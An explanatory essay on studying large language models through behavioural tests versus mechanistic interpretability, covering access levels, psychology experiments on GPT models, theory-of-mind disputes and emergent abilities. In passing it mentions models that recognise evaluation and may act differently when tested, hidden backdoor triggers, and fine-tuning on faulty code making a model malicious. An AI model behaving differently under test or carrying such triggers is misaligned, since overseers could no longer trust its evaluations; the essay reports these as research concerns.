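# The case for studying frontier AI models by their behaviour, and its limits

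## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation to write an answer, a piece of software or a plan. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

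A model's computation involves two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are fixed after training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Large models have billions of them. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. A developer can therefore have all of a model's weights and still not know why it gave a certain answer.

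A behavioural test varies a model's input and measures its output, without examining its internal workings. Mechanistic analysis, also called mechanistic interpretability, explains a behaviour by the computations in the model's weights and activations that produce it. This often involves isolating a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce the behaviour. Suppose a model seems to give worse medical advice to people who misspell words. A behavioural researcher would send it the same 500 questions with and without spelling mistakes and compare the answers. A mechanistic researcher would look for activations that respond to the mistakes, alter them, and check whether the advice improves.

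### Levels of access

The developer decides which of these a researcher can do. Most people reach a model through a chat window or through a connection that lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Someone with white-box access can also read and change the weights and activations. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

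Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to it. A closed model is available only through its developer's interface. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term "outside-the-box" for the training data, code, documentation and internal test results that a developer may withhold even when the weights are public.

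Several levels of access lie in between. Some interfaces reveal log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once in a thousand tries, and a researcher who sees only finished text has to make those tries to estimate it. An interface that reveals the log-probability (about −6.9, in natural logarithms) gives the figure in one query. Developers have a reason to withhold these numbers, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture. Some interfaces also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on data the customer chooses and can bring out abilities the model does not normally show. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read this raw "chain of thought" can often tell whether a model is refusing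 a task or cannot do it. This reasoning is still text the model wrote, so reading it is different from reading the model's activations.

People often call the middle of this range "grey-box" access, but they disagree about where it begins and ends. The newest detailed scheme comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and it differs from the older one on fine-tuning:

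| What the researcher can reach | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | black-box | black-box |
| Raw chain of thought | not listed | black-box |
| Log-probabilities | grey-box | grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | white-box | grey-box |
| Full access to activations and gradients (the signals that steer training) | white-box | white-box |

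*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" in a different sense, to mean access to the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model, but not to the model's internals. Naming the specific kind of access (log-probabilities, fine-tuning, raw reasoning) is safer than relying on a colour label.

The same model can also be closed to one researcher and partly open to another. Outside evaluators have usually had black-box access and little time; Charnock and colleagues note that two of them got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In 2026 a few evaluators got more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including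 raw chains of thought. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) a team of six working there for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A university laboratory without such an agreement still works through the public interface.

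### The four premises

The argument for studying the largest models by their behaviour has a compact statement in *Machine Psychology*, by Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, in the version of August 2024. The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and German research institutes, propose to treat language models as participants in psychology experiments. Their reasons take up one paragraph of the introduction and come to four premises:

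1. Users meet a model through its behaviour, so behaviour is what people ultimately care about most.
2. That behaviour is often too complex to predict from the current mechanistic understanding of weights and activations.
3. Many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters, and behavioural methods carry over to models of that size.
4. Researchers outside the companies can apply these methods to closed models.

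The premise about users is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that behaviour needs explaining. It leaves the method open, because a mechanistic analysis also explains behaviour. The premise about closed models is true in practice, within the limits of what the interface offers, which can change from day to day.

The premise about size contains two claims. The first is that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in tests of smaller models and present in tests of larger ones. If so, a researcher who studies only small models, because they are easier to take apart, will never see the behaviour that depends on these abilities. The second is that behavioural methods "scale gracefully with model size". The authors' reason is that these methods treat behaviour itself as the variable to measure, and the design of such an experiment does not involve the number of weights.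 Cen and Alur make the same observation about audits. If a developer changes a model's architecture, an auditor can keep using the same black-box test, provided that the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about complexity. If people who hold a model's weights could reliably predict from them what it will do, behavioural tests would only be a stopgap for people without the weights. Yet Hagendorff and colleagues give this premise only one sentence and one citation, to a 2003 paper about human brains by Georg Grön and four co-authors. A conference abstract by the same five researchers, *Different neural networks during memory encoding* (2005), appears to describe the same study. In it, 14 Chinese volunteers brought up with Chinese writing and 12 Caucasian volunteers brought up with German writing learned ten abstract designs over five rounds in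 a brain scanner. The groups remembered the designs equally well, but different brain regions were active. In the first round, the Chinese group relied more on frontal and parietal cortex, while the Caucasian group relied more on areas at the back of the brain and the right hippocampus.

This is good evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same performance, but not that a mechanism, once understood, fails to predict performance. If anything, the result is a problem for psychologists, because it means that one cannot infer the mechanism from the behaviour. The premise may well be true of language models, but the citation does not show it, and the evidence for or against it has to come from experiments with the models themselves. Because of the word "current", the sentence describes only the tools of 2024, and better tools could make it false.

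Some researchers who argue for behavioural tests also see value in interpretability, and do not want either method to replace the other. They hope that careful behavioural tests will reveal something about mechanisms indirectly. Borrowing from psychology, they reason that a model with some inner capacity X should show behaviour Y, and a model without it should show behaviour Z. This inference is only as good as the controls that rule out other causes of Y. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) calls for combining the two methods, using interpretability to link observed behaviours to the mechanisms beneath them, and warns that many psychological tests carry assumptions about people that do not transfer to machines.

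### Two forerunners

Parts of the argument are older than ChatGPT. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a science that would study algorithms as biologists study animals, by observation and experiment in the settings where they act. They had in mind news rankings, trading programs and driverless cars. *Machine Psychology* repeats two of their reasons. The public can often see only the inputs and outputs of a commercial system, and even someone with the source code may find that it gives "insufficient predictive power" over what the system does. Their plan also includes the study of mechanism. It follows the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues say that answering the first question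 for machines will take continued work on interpretability.

The other forerunner is an experiment that bears directly on the premise about complexity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could compare their results with the right answer. A simulation tracked all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games, and the researchers treated three of these games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as behaviours of the chip.

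First they imitated brain lesions by disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. The loss of any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 transistors stopped exactly one game each. Those 186 carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need at start-up and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Next they looked for "tuning", as neuroscientists do when they find a cell that responds to a certain stimulus. Some transistors switched in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the wiring shows that the examples they present have no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors together correctly recovered the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing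 memory, but this explained very little about how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording had better access to a microprocessor than white-box access gives to a language model. They could see every connection and state, change any of them, and consult a textbook that explained how the processor worked. They still fell well short of a satisfying understanding. The essay *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* discusses the experiment at length and uses it to question whether examining the processor is the best way to find the processes that govern behaviour.

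That reading goes further than the experiment supports. Jonas and Kording blame the methods then in use, and suggest better theories of what to look for, analysis that can find structure at several levels, and experiments that isolate one computation at a time. The last of these amounts to better behavioural work. Whether a game starts is a crude measure, and they think they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. The experiment does show that having access to a system's internals is different from understanding them. Whether the newer methods for language models do better is an open question, which a result from 2017 cannot settle.

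### Three meanings of "scales"

The claim that a method scales can mean that the procedure still runs on a larger model, that the computing and labour it requires remain manageable, or that its conclusions remain valid. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and *Machine Psychology* does not specify which it means. Each case that follows, whether behavioural or mechanistic, needs evidence for all three.

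The strongest argument for behavioural tests is that researchers can use the same procedure on different models. A set of 200 written questions works on a model of any size because it needs only text input and output. A test that also uses log-probabilities works only as long as the developer reveals them. Mechanistic methods are not guaranteed to work when applied to another model, and researchers cannot use them at all without access to the weights.

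It is less clear whether behavioural tests are cheaper than mechanistic study. Cen and Alur count low cost among the advantages of black-box audits, since nobody has to redesign the audit for each system. But small changes of wording can change a model's answers, so Hagendorff and colleagues advise researchers to write many versions of each task. Long free-form answers also need a grader, either a person or another model. This work doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, but it grows with the variety of things a model can do, which tends to increase with size. Mechanistic study requires computing power to process activations and people's time to work out what the components do.

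The real disagreement is about validity. A test can run easily on a new model but no longer measure what it measured on the old one, for instance because the questions were in the new model's training data and it repeats the answers. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system treats a test like any other input, and a model with evaluation awareness, which recognises that it is or may be under test, might not. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers choose the ones that seem relevant and can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour.

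A mechanistic explanation that fits a small model or a handful of prompts may also fail on another model or prompt, just as a theory of *Donkey Kong* transistors would have failed on a fourth game.

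## Psychology experiments on language models, from GPT-3 to the present

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to test a large language model with standard experiments from cognitive psychology. They used the public interface to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

The first tests were twelve vignettes, short written problems from well-known studies. The most famous describes a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second option, as people tend to. That option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

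Small changes to the problems spoiled this resemblance. In Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7, whereas most people pick A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, it picked A and K. They also garbled a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, so that "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", and GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost ten cents, the usual wrong answer to the original. Its training text probably contained these puzzles, or close copies, a problem researchers call contamination. A correct answer, or even a typically human mistake, may therefore be reproduced from that text.

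Binz and Schulz therefore turned to experiments in which a program generates each problem. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance. The largest model also showed three of six known human biases, such as preferring a sure win to a risky one with a slightly higher expected value. In another task, it chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs it had to learn. It fell short of the best possible choice by 2.72 points on average, compared with 3.24 for people. The scores alone don't show how their strategies differed. People deliberately try the less familiar option when they have many turns left to use what they learn, and GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so.

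Two of the experiments tested for deliberation and got opposite results. In one, GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three trick questions. In the other, the player picks a spaceship to one of two planets and trades with aliens there for treasure. Each ship usually goes to its own planet, but three flights in ten go to the other one. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again after finding treasure, even if it went to the wrong planet. A player who understands the flights will switch in that case, because the other ship usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. GPT-3 tended to switch, which psychologists take as a sign of planning. The conflict raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Either GPT-3 had no general tendency to deliberate, or one of the tests did not measure it.

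### The biases that disappeared

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to (in a later version of the study) GPT-4, on the same 200 reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. The problems were new, to reduce contamination. Of these, 150 followed the three patterns of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the trick questions that GPT-3 had failed. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model must say when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, but the tempting one is 30. The other 50 were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (the church is in Barcelona).

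Someone who answers "Gaudí" has fallen for the illusion only if they know where the church is. As a control, whenever a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers reset it and asked for the location directly. If it did not know, they counted the original answer as an ordinary error. They also gave 500 people four of the problems each, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

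| | Reflection problems: correct | Reflection problems: tempting wrong answer | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that missed the point of the question. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models scored 15% on the reflection problems, but all except one of their correct answers came on a single type of problem, where repeating the most frequent number in the question happens to work. The larger GPT-3 models understood the problems well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and did so more often than people. With ChatGPT, this error almost disappeared. Anyone who had studied only davinci-003 would have found a human-like bias that ChatGPT mostly lacked.

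The cause is harder to establish. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning on the reflection problems, which probably helped. But when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right and ChatGPT-3.5's score did not change significantly. Size is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further, and the two were probably about the same size. The new training may have included similar puzzles. Davinci-003's score on the doubling problems rose from 12% to 92% when the prompt included seven solved problems, so even a few examples can help a lot. This explanation fits the illusions less well, since they have little in common with one another. The experiments showed that the bias had gone and ruled out some explanations, but OpenAI had disclosed so little about the training that the researchers could only speculate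 about the cause.

### What carries over to a larger model

Running the same 200 problems on models of such different sizes required no change to the experiment. The statistical calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. If a model answers 200 independent questions and gets 70% right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 6 percentage points, so it runs from 64% to 76%. To halve the interval, a researcher needs 800 questions, whether the model is small or large.

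A lot depends on the word "independent". Suppose the 200 questions were really 20 templates with ten variants each, and the model always got all ten variants of a template right or all ten wrong. The researcher would then have only 20 independent results, and the interval would extend 20 points either way. Problems such as "A pear and a fridge together cost $140", repeated 50 times with other objects and prices, come fairly close to this. (The formula also breaks down when a sample contains no failures, which matters for rare behaviours.)

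More fundamentally, sampling error covers only the chance involved in which questions a researcher chose. A score can have a very narrow confidence interval even if the questions measure the wrong thing. The best-known example of this worry is the dispute over false beliefs.

### Popcorn, chocolate and false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the child knows to be untrue. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the reasoning-trap study, gave language models two classic types of false-belief task. In "unexpected contents" tasks, a container has a misleading label, and in "unexpected transfer" tasks, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Kosinski reported that the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, performed about as well as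 nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously.

Ullman (2023) responded to Kosinski within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He altered details of Kosinski's stories in ways that should change the answer. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and Ullman recorded the probability the model gave each completion.

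| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Kosinski's original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answer "chocolate" is right only for the original version. GPT-3.5 failed in a similar way on the transfer stories. In one, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and both later return to the room. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, although Mark himself had moved it.

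Even these failures depended on wording. With the transparent bag, Ullman also tried an indirect prompt, in which Sam was delighted with her find and loved eating something. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, with chocolate ahead at 53%. Ullman traced the mistake to an extra space before one of the sentences, which a person would not notice. This is a good reason to test many versions of each item, as Hagendorff and colleagues advise in *Machine Psychology*, whether a study finds failures or successes.

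Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% of multiplication, because it has evidently not learned a general procedure, which would have worked on the larger numbers too. This is persuasive against the claim that GPT-3.5 tracked beliefs reliably, but it is weaker evidence about which step went wrong. Ullman allows that some of the errors might come from a poor grasp of the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by altering the transparent-container story one step at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail because they miss the ordinary inference that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. A model could make that mistake and still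 be able to reason about beliefs if told what the character had seen.

Psychologists call this the difference between performance, what someone does in a particular test, and competence, what they are able to do. It makes failures hard to interpret. Passes can also mislead, and researchers use controls to detect those that happen for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that a participant could pass false-belief tasks by assuming that the character is always mistaken. A matching story in which the character is right would reveal this. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives an example in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered correctly when Natalie had left the room before the move, but got it wrong when she had stayed, which is the easier version. This is probably because the harder version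 resembles a famous test that appears in the training data. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the 1900s, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the people watching.

Later studies were more careful and generally more favourable to the models. For the version Kosinski published in 2024, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. It was a stronger model than GPT-3.5 but matched younger children, probably because the test had become harder to pass by a shortcut. This suggests that a model's "mental age" depends as much on the test as on the model. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that Kosinski's control trials exclude simple rules of thumb, but want researchers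 to rule out other explanations too, such as learned associations.

The largest comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at detecting a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people on that one test. Follow-up experiments, which were also behavioural and did not examine the models' activations, changed the interpretation of both faux pas results. They showed that LLaMA2's lead was illusory and may have come from a bias towards saying that the speaker did not know, and that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

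### Questionnaires and conduct

Asking a model what it is like takes less work than testing its behaviour, and many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires written for people. *The Personality Illusion* tests whether the answers predict how the models behave. It gave 12 models trained to follow instructions questionnaires on the five standard personality traits and on self-control, then gave the same models tasks that psychologists have linked to those traits. In the risk-taking task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, hears that the user disagrees, and can then change its answer.

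On personality questionnaires, instruction-trained models gave steadier answers than models that had only been pretrained, and their traits correlated with one another much as they do in people. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction known from human studies, when chance would give 50%. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its sycophancy.

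This is strong evidence against using a questionnaire to forecast what a model will do. It does not show whether the questionnaires or the tasks are at fault, since the tasks also come from research on people and may not measure risk-taking or sycophancy in a model. The larger models did somewhat better. The links between questionnaire answers and behaviour went in the same direction as in people 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen models tested, though only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. Newer models might do better still, but finding out would require repeating the study.

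### The cost of keeping up

Most behavioural tests need this kind of renewal, because models improve enough to pass them, as they did with the reasoning traps, and because published tests can end up in training data. Ullman declined to release a systematic set of altered stories because developers' models would learn it in training, and passing would then not show what they had understood. He apologised in a footnote for the help his own paper would give them.

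*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions that most people find simple and leading models still sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, collected failures that users had posted online, ran a pilot with 500 prompts and sorted the results into 23 skills. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four, each family built from one original question, and the researchers have published only about a fifth of the prompts.

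*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Given four tries, they solved at least one question in every family of variants. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

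Part of that gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The consistency score is a much better guide to what happens when someone relies on a model for a chain of simple steps, but a low score isn't necessarily a sign of a hidden weakness. The question set also leaves out everything that all five models could already do, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model fails on easy questions in general.

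The exam also shows why testing takes more work as models improve. Binz and Schulz could learn something from twelve puzzles copied from the literature. By 2026, it took several leading models just to find which easy questions were still worth asking, and the best models tested are again close to the maximum single-try score. Differences near the top are also harder to measure. Even if all 544 prompts were independent, a score of 97% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the spread among the five best models is mostly within sampling error.

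### Does a claim about belief need behaviour?

These experiments measure what models do. Some researchers think a model's activations can also reveal what it believes. They train a probe, a small separate classifier, on the model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. If the probe can then sort new sentences into true and false, they infer that the model represents truth, and that this representation may amount to belief.

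Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a successful probe does not by itself show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Acceptance is the philosophical term for acting on a claim without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to the next. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to help.

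They also think that behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms, and take an example from the essay *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. To study how weakly electric fish process signals, biologists had applied electric fields to the fish's whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce small, local signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied local signals themselves, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

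I find the first half of the argument convincing, but it supports something slightly different from its conclusion.

The popcorn story showed that one setting is not enough to tell belief from acceptance, and this is true of both outputs and activations. The two differ in how they vary across contexts, and a researcher with white-box access can run a probe in each context while also recording what the model does. Friedman and Duede nearly grant this when they call designing a suitable dataset for probes "a research task in itself".

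Friedman and Duede's main example is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, in which models gave their opinion on questions such as a ban on single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, their stated opinions shifted, and their choices shifted accordingly. This does not settle whether their beliefs changed, because a model that had merely accepted the other side's position for the rest of the conversation would behave in the same way. Friedman and Duede concede that a model may not hold the beliefs it states, and say that the result can stand without any reference to beliefs. That position is reasonable, and behaviour may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation. But their argument supports studying behaviour instead of belief more than it offers a way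 to find out what a model believes.

They recommend "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. When they apply this to behaviour, however, they describe a different requirement, that failure should almost certainly mean the ability is absent, at least in that context. Kosinski's original popcorn story did not meet Mayo's requirement, because a model that just repeated the label would have passed. That model would fail Ullman's version with a transparent bag, but this version does not meet the second requirement, because a model that has the ability may still fail if it does not realise that Sam can see the popcorn.

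## Emergent abilities and emergent misalignment

The case for behavioural tests depends mostly on the premise that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its weights. Two discoveries surprised people who work on language models. Larger models had abilities that smaller ones seemed to lack, and a little extra training on faulty code made a well-behaved model malicious on unrelated subjects. These discoveries test the premise because they raise the question of whether anyone could have predicted them from smaller models or from the weights.

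### Abilities that appeared with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities from published results. In a typical example, scores stay close to chance across several model sizes and then climb steeply. On an arithmetic test covering three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger models would fail too.

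At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. GPT-3's developers had not foreseen that a larger model of the same general kind would be enough, even though they had all of GPT-3's weights.

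The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data. A statement such as "arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore describes one family of models and how they were trained.

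### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

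| Accuracy per token | Exact matches on a ten-token answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As the model improves, the right-hand column falls steadily, while the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. With 200 questions, the model in the first row has an 82% chance of scoring zero, so a researcher would probably conclude that it cannot do the task.

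Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the well-established finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. The usual measure of this error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the loss for a model with *N* parameters is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative, then the probability of a correct token is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). An exact match on *L* tokens has roughly that probability to the power *L*. If, for example, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, starting from a model that gets half its tokens right, accuracy per token goes from 50% to 71, 84, 92 and 96%, while exact matches on ten tokens go from 0.1% to 3, 18, 42 and 65%.

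They tested the idea on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from exact match to the number of tokens that would need correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact-match scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading, both all-or-nothing. They also created a jump on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. These networks improved smoothly with size, but appeared to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

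This is convincing for arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had raised the possibility themselves, and found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models that scored near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent.

### Forecasting the scores that matter

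Smooth progress per token makes it easier to forecast a large model's performance from small ones. But people often need the whole answer to be right, since an account number with one wrong digit is useless. A forecaster therefore has to convert the per-token measure into the score that matters, which is difficult for multiple-choice questions.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed the amount of computing used in training. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer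 by the total probability of all the options on offer, as the scoring requires. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option, out of four, a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. A forecast therefore has to cover the wrong options on each question, and the errors do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. The earlier paper had made some of LaMDA's jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option. Here the Brier score did not restore the link between performance and compute.

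Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models' scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study with their loss on general text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed a smooth trend that one could use to forecast a better model's score. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend. The results also depended on the set-up. One test of common-sense knowledge gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Both studies used fairly small models, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may solve the problem.

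Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, got better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss, with the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α. *Q* is the accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is the compute, and *A* and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. Each time an increase in compute halves the right-hand side, the accuracy rises to its square root, so 25% becomes 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the constants on smaller training runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6.

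That is accurate enough to be useful to a developer, but the fit used only runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A developer can therefore use the formula to predict how quickly an ability will improve once there are signs of it, but not when flat scores will start to rise, which was the original puzzle.

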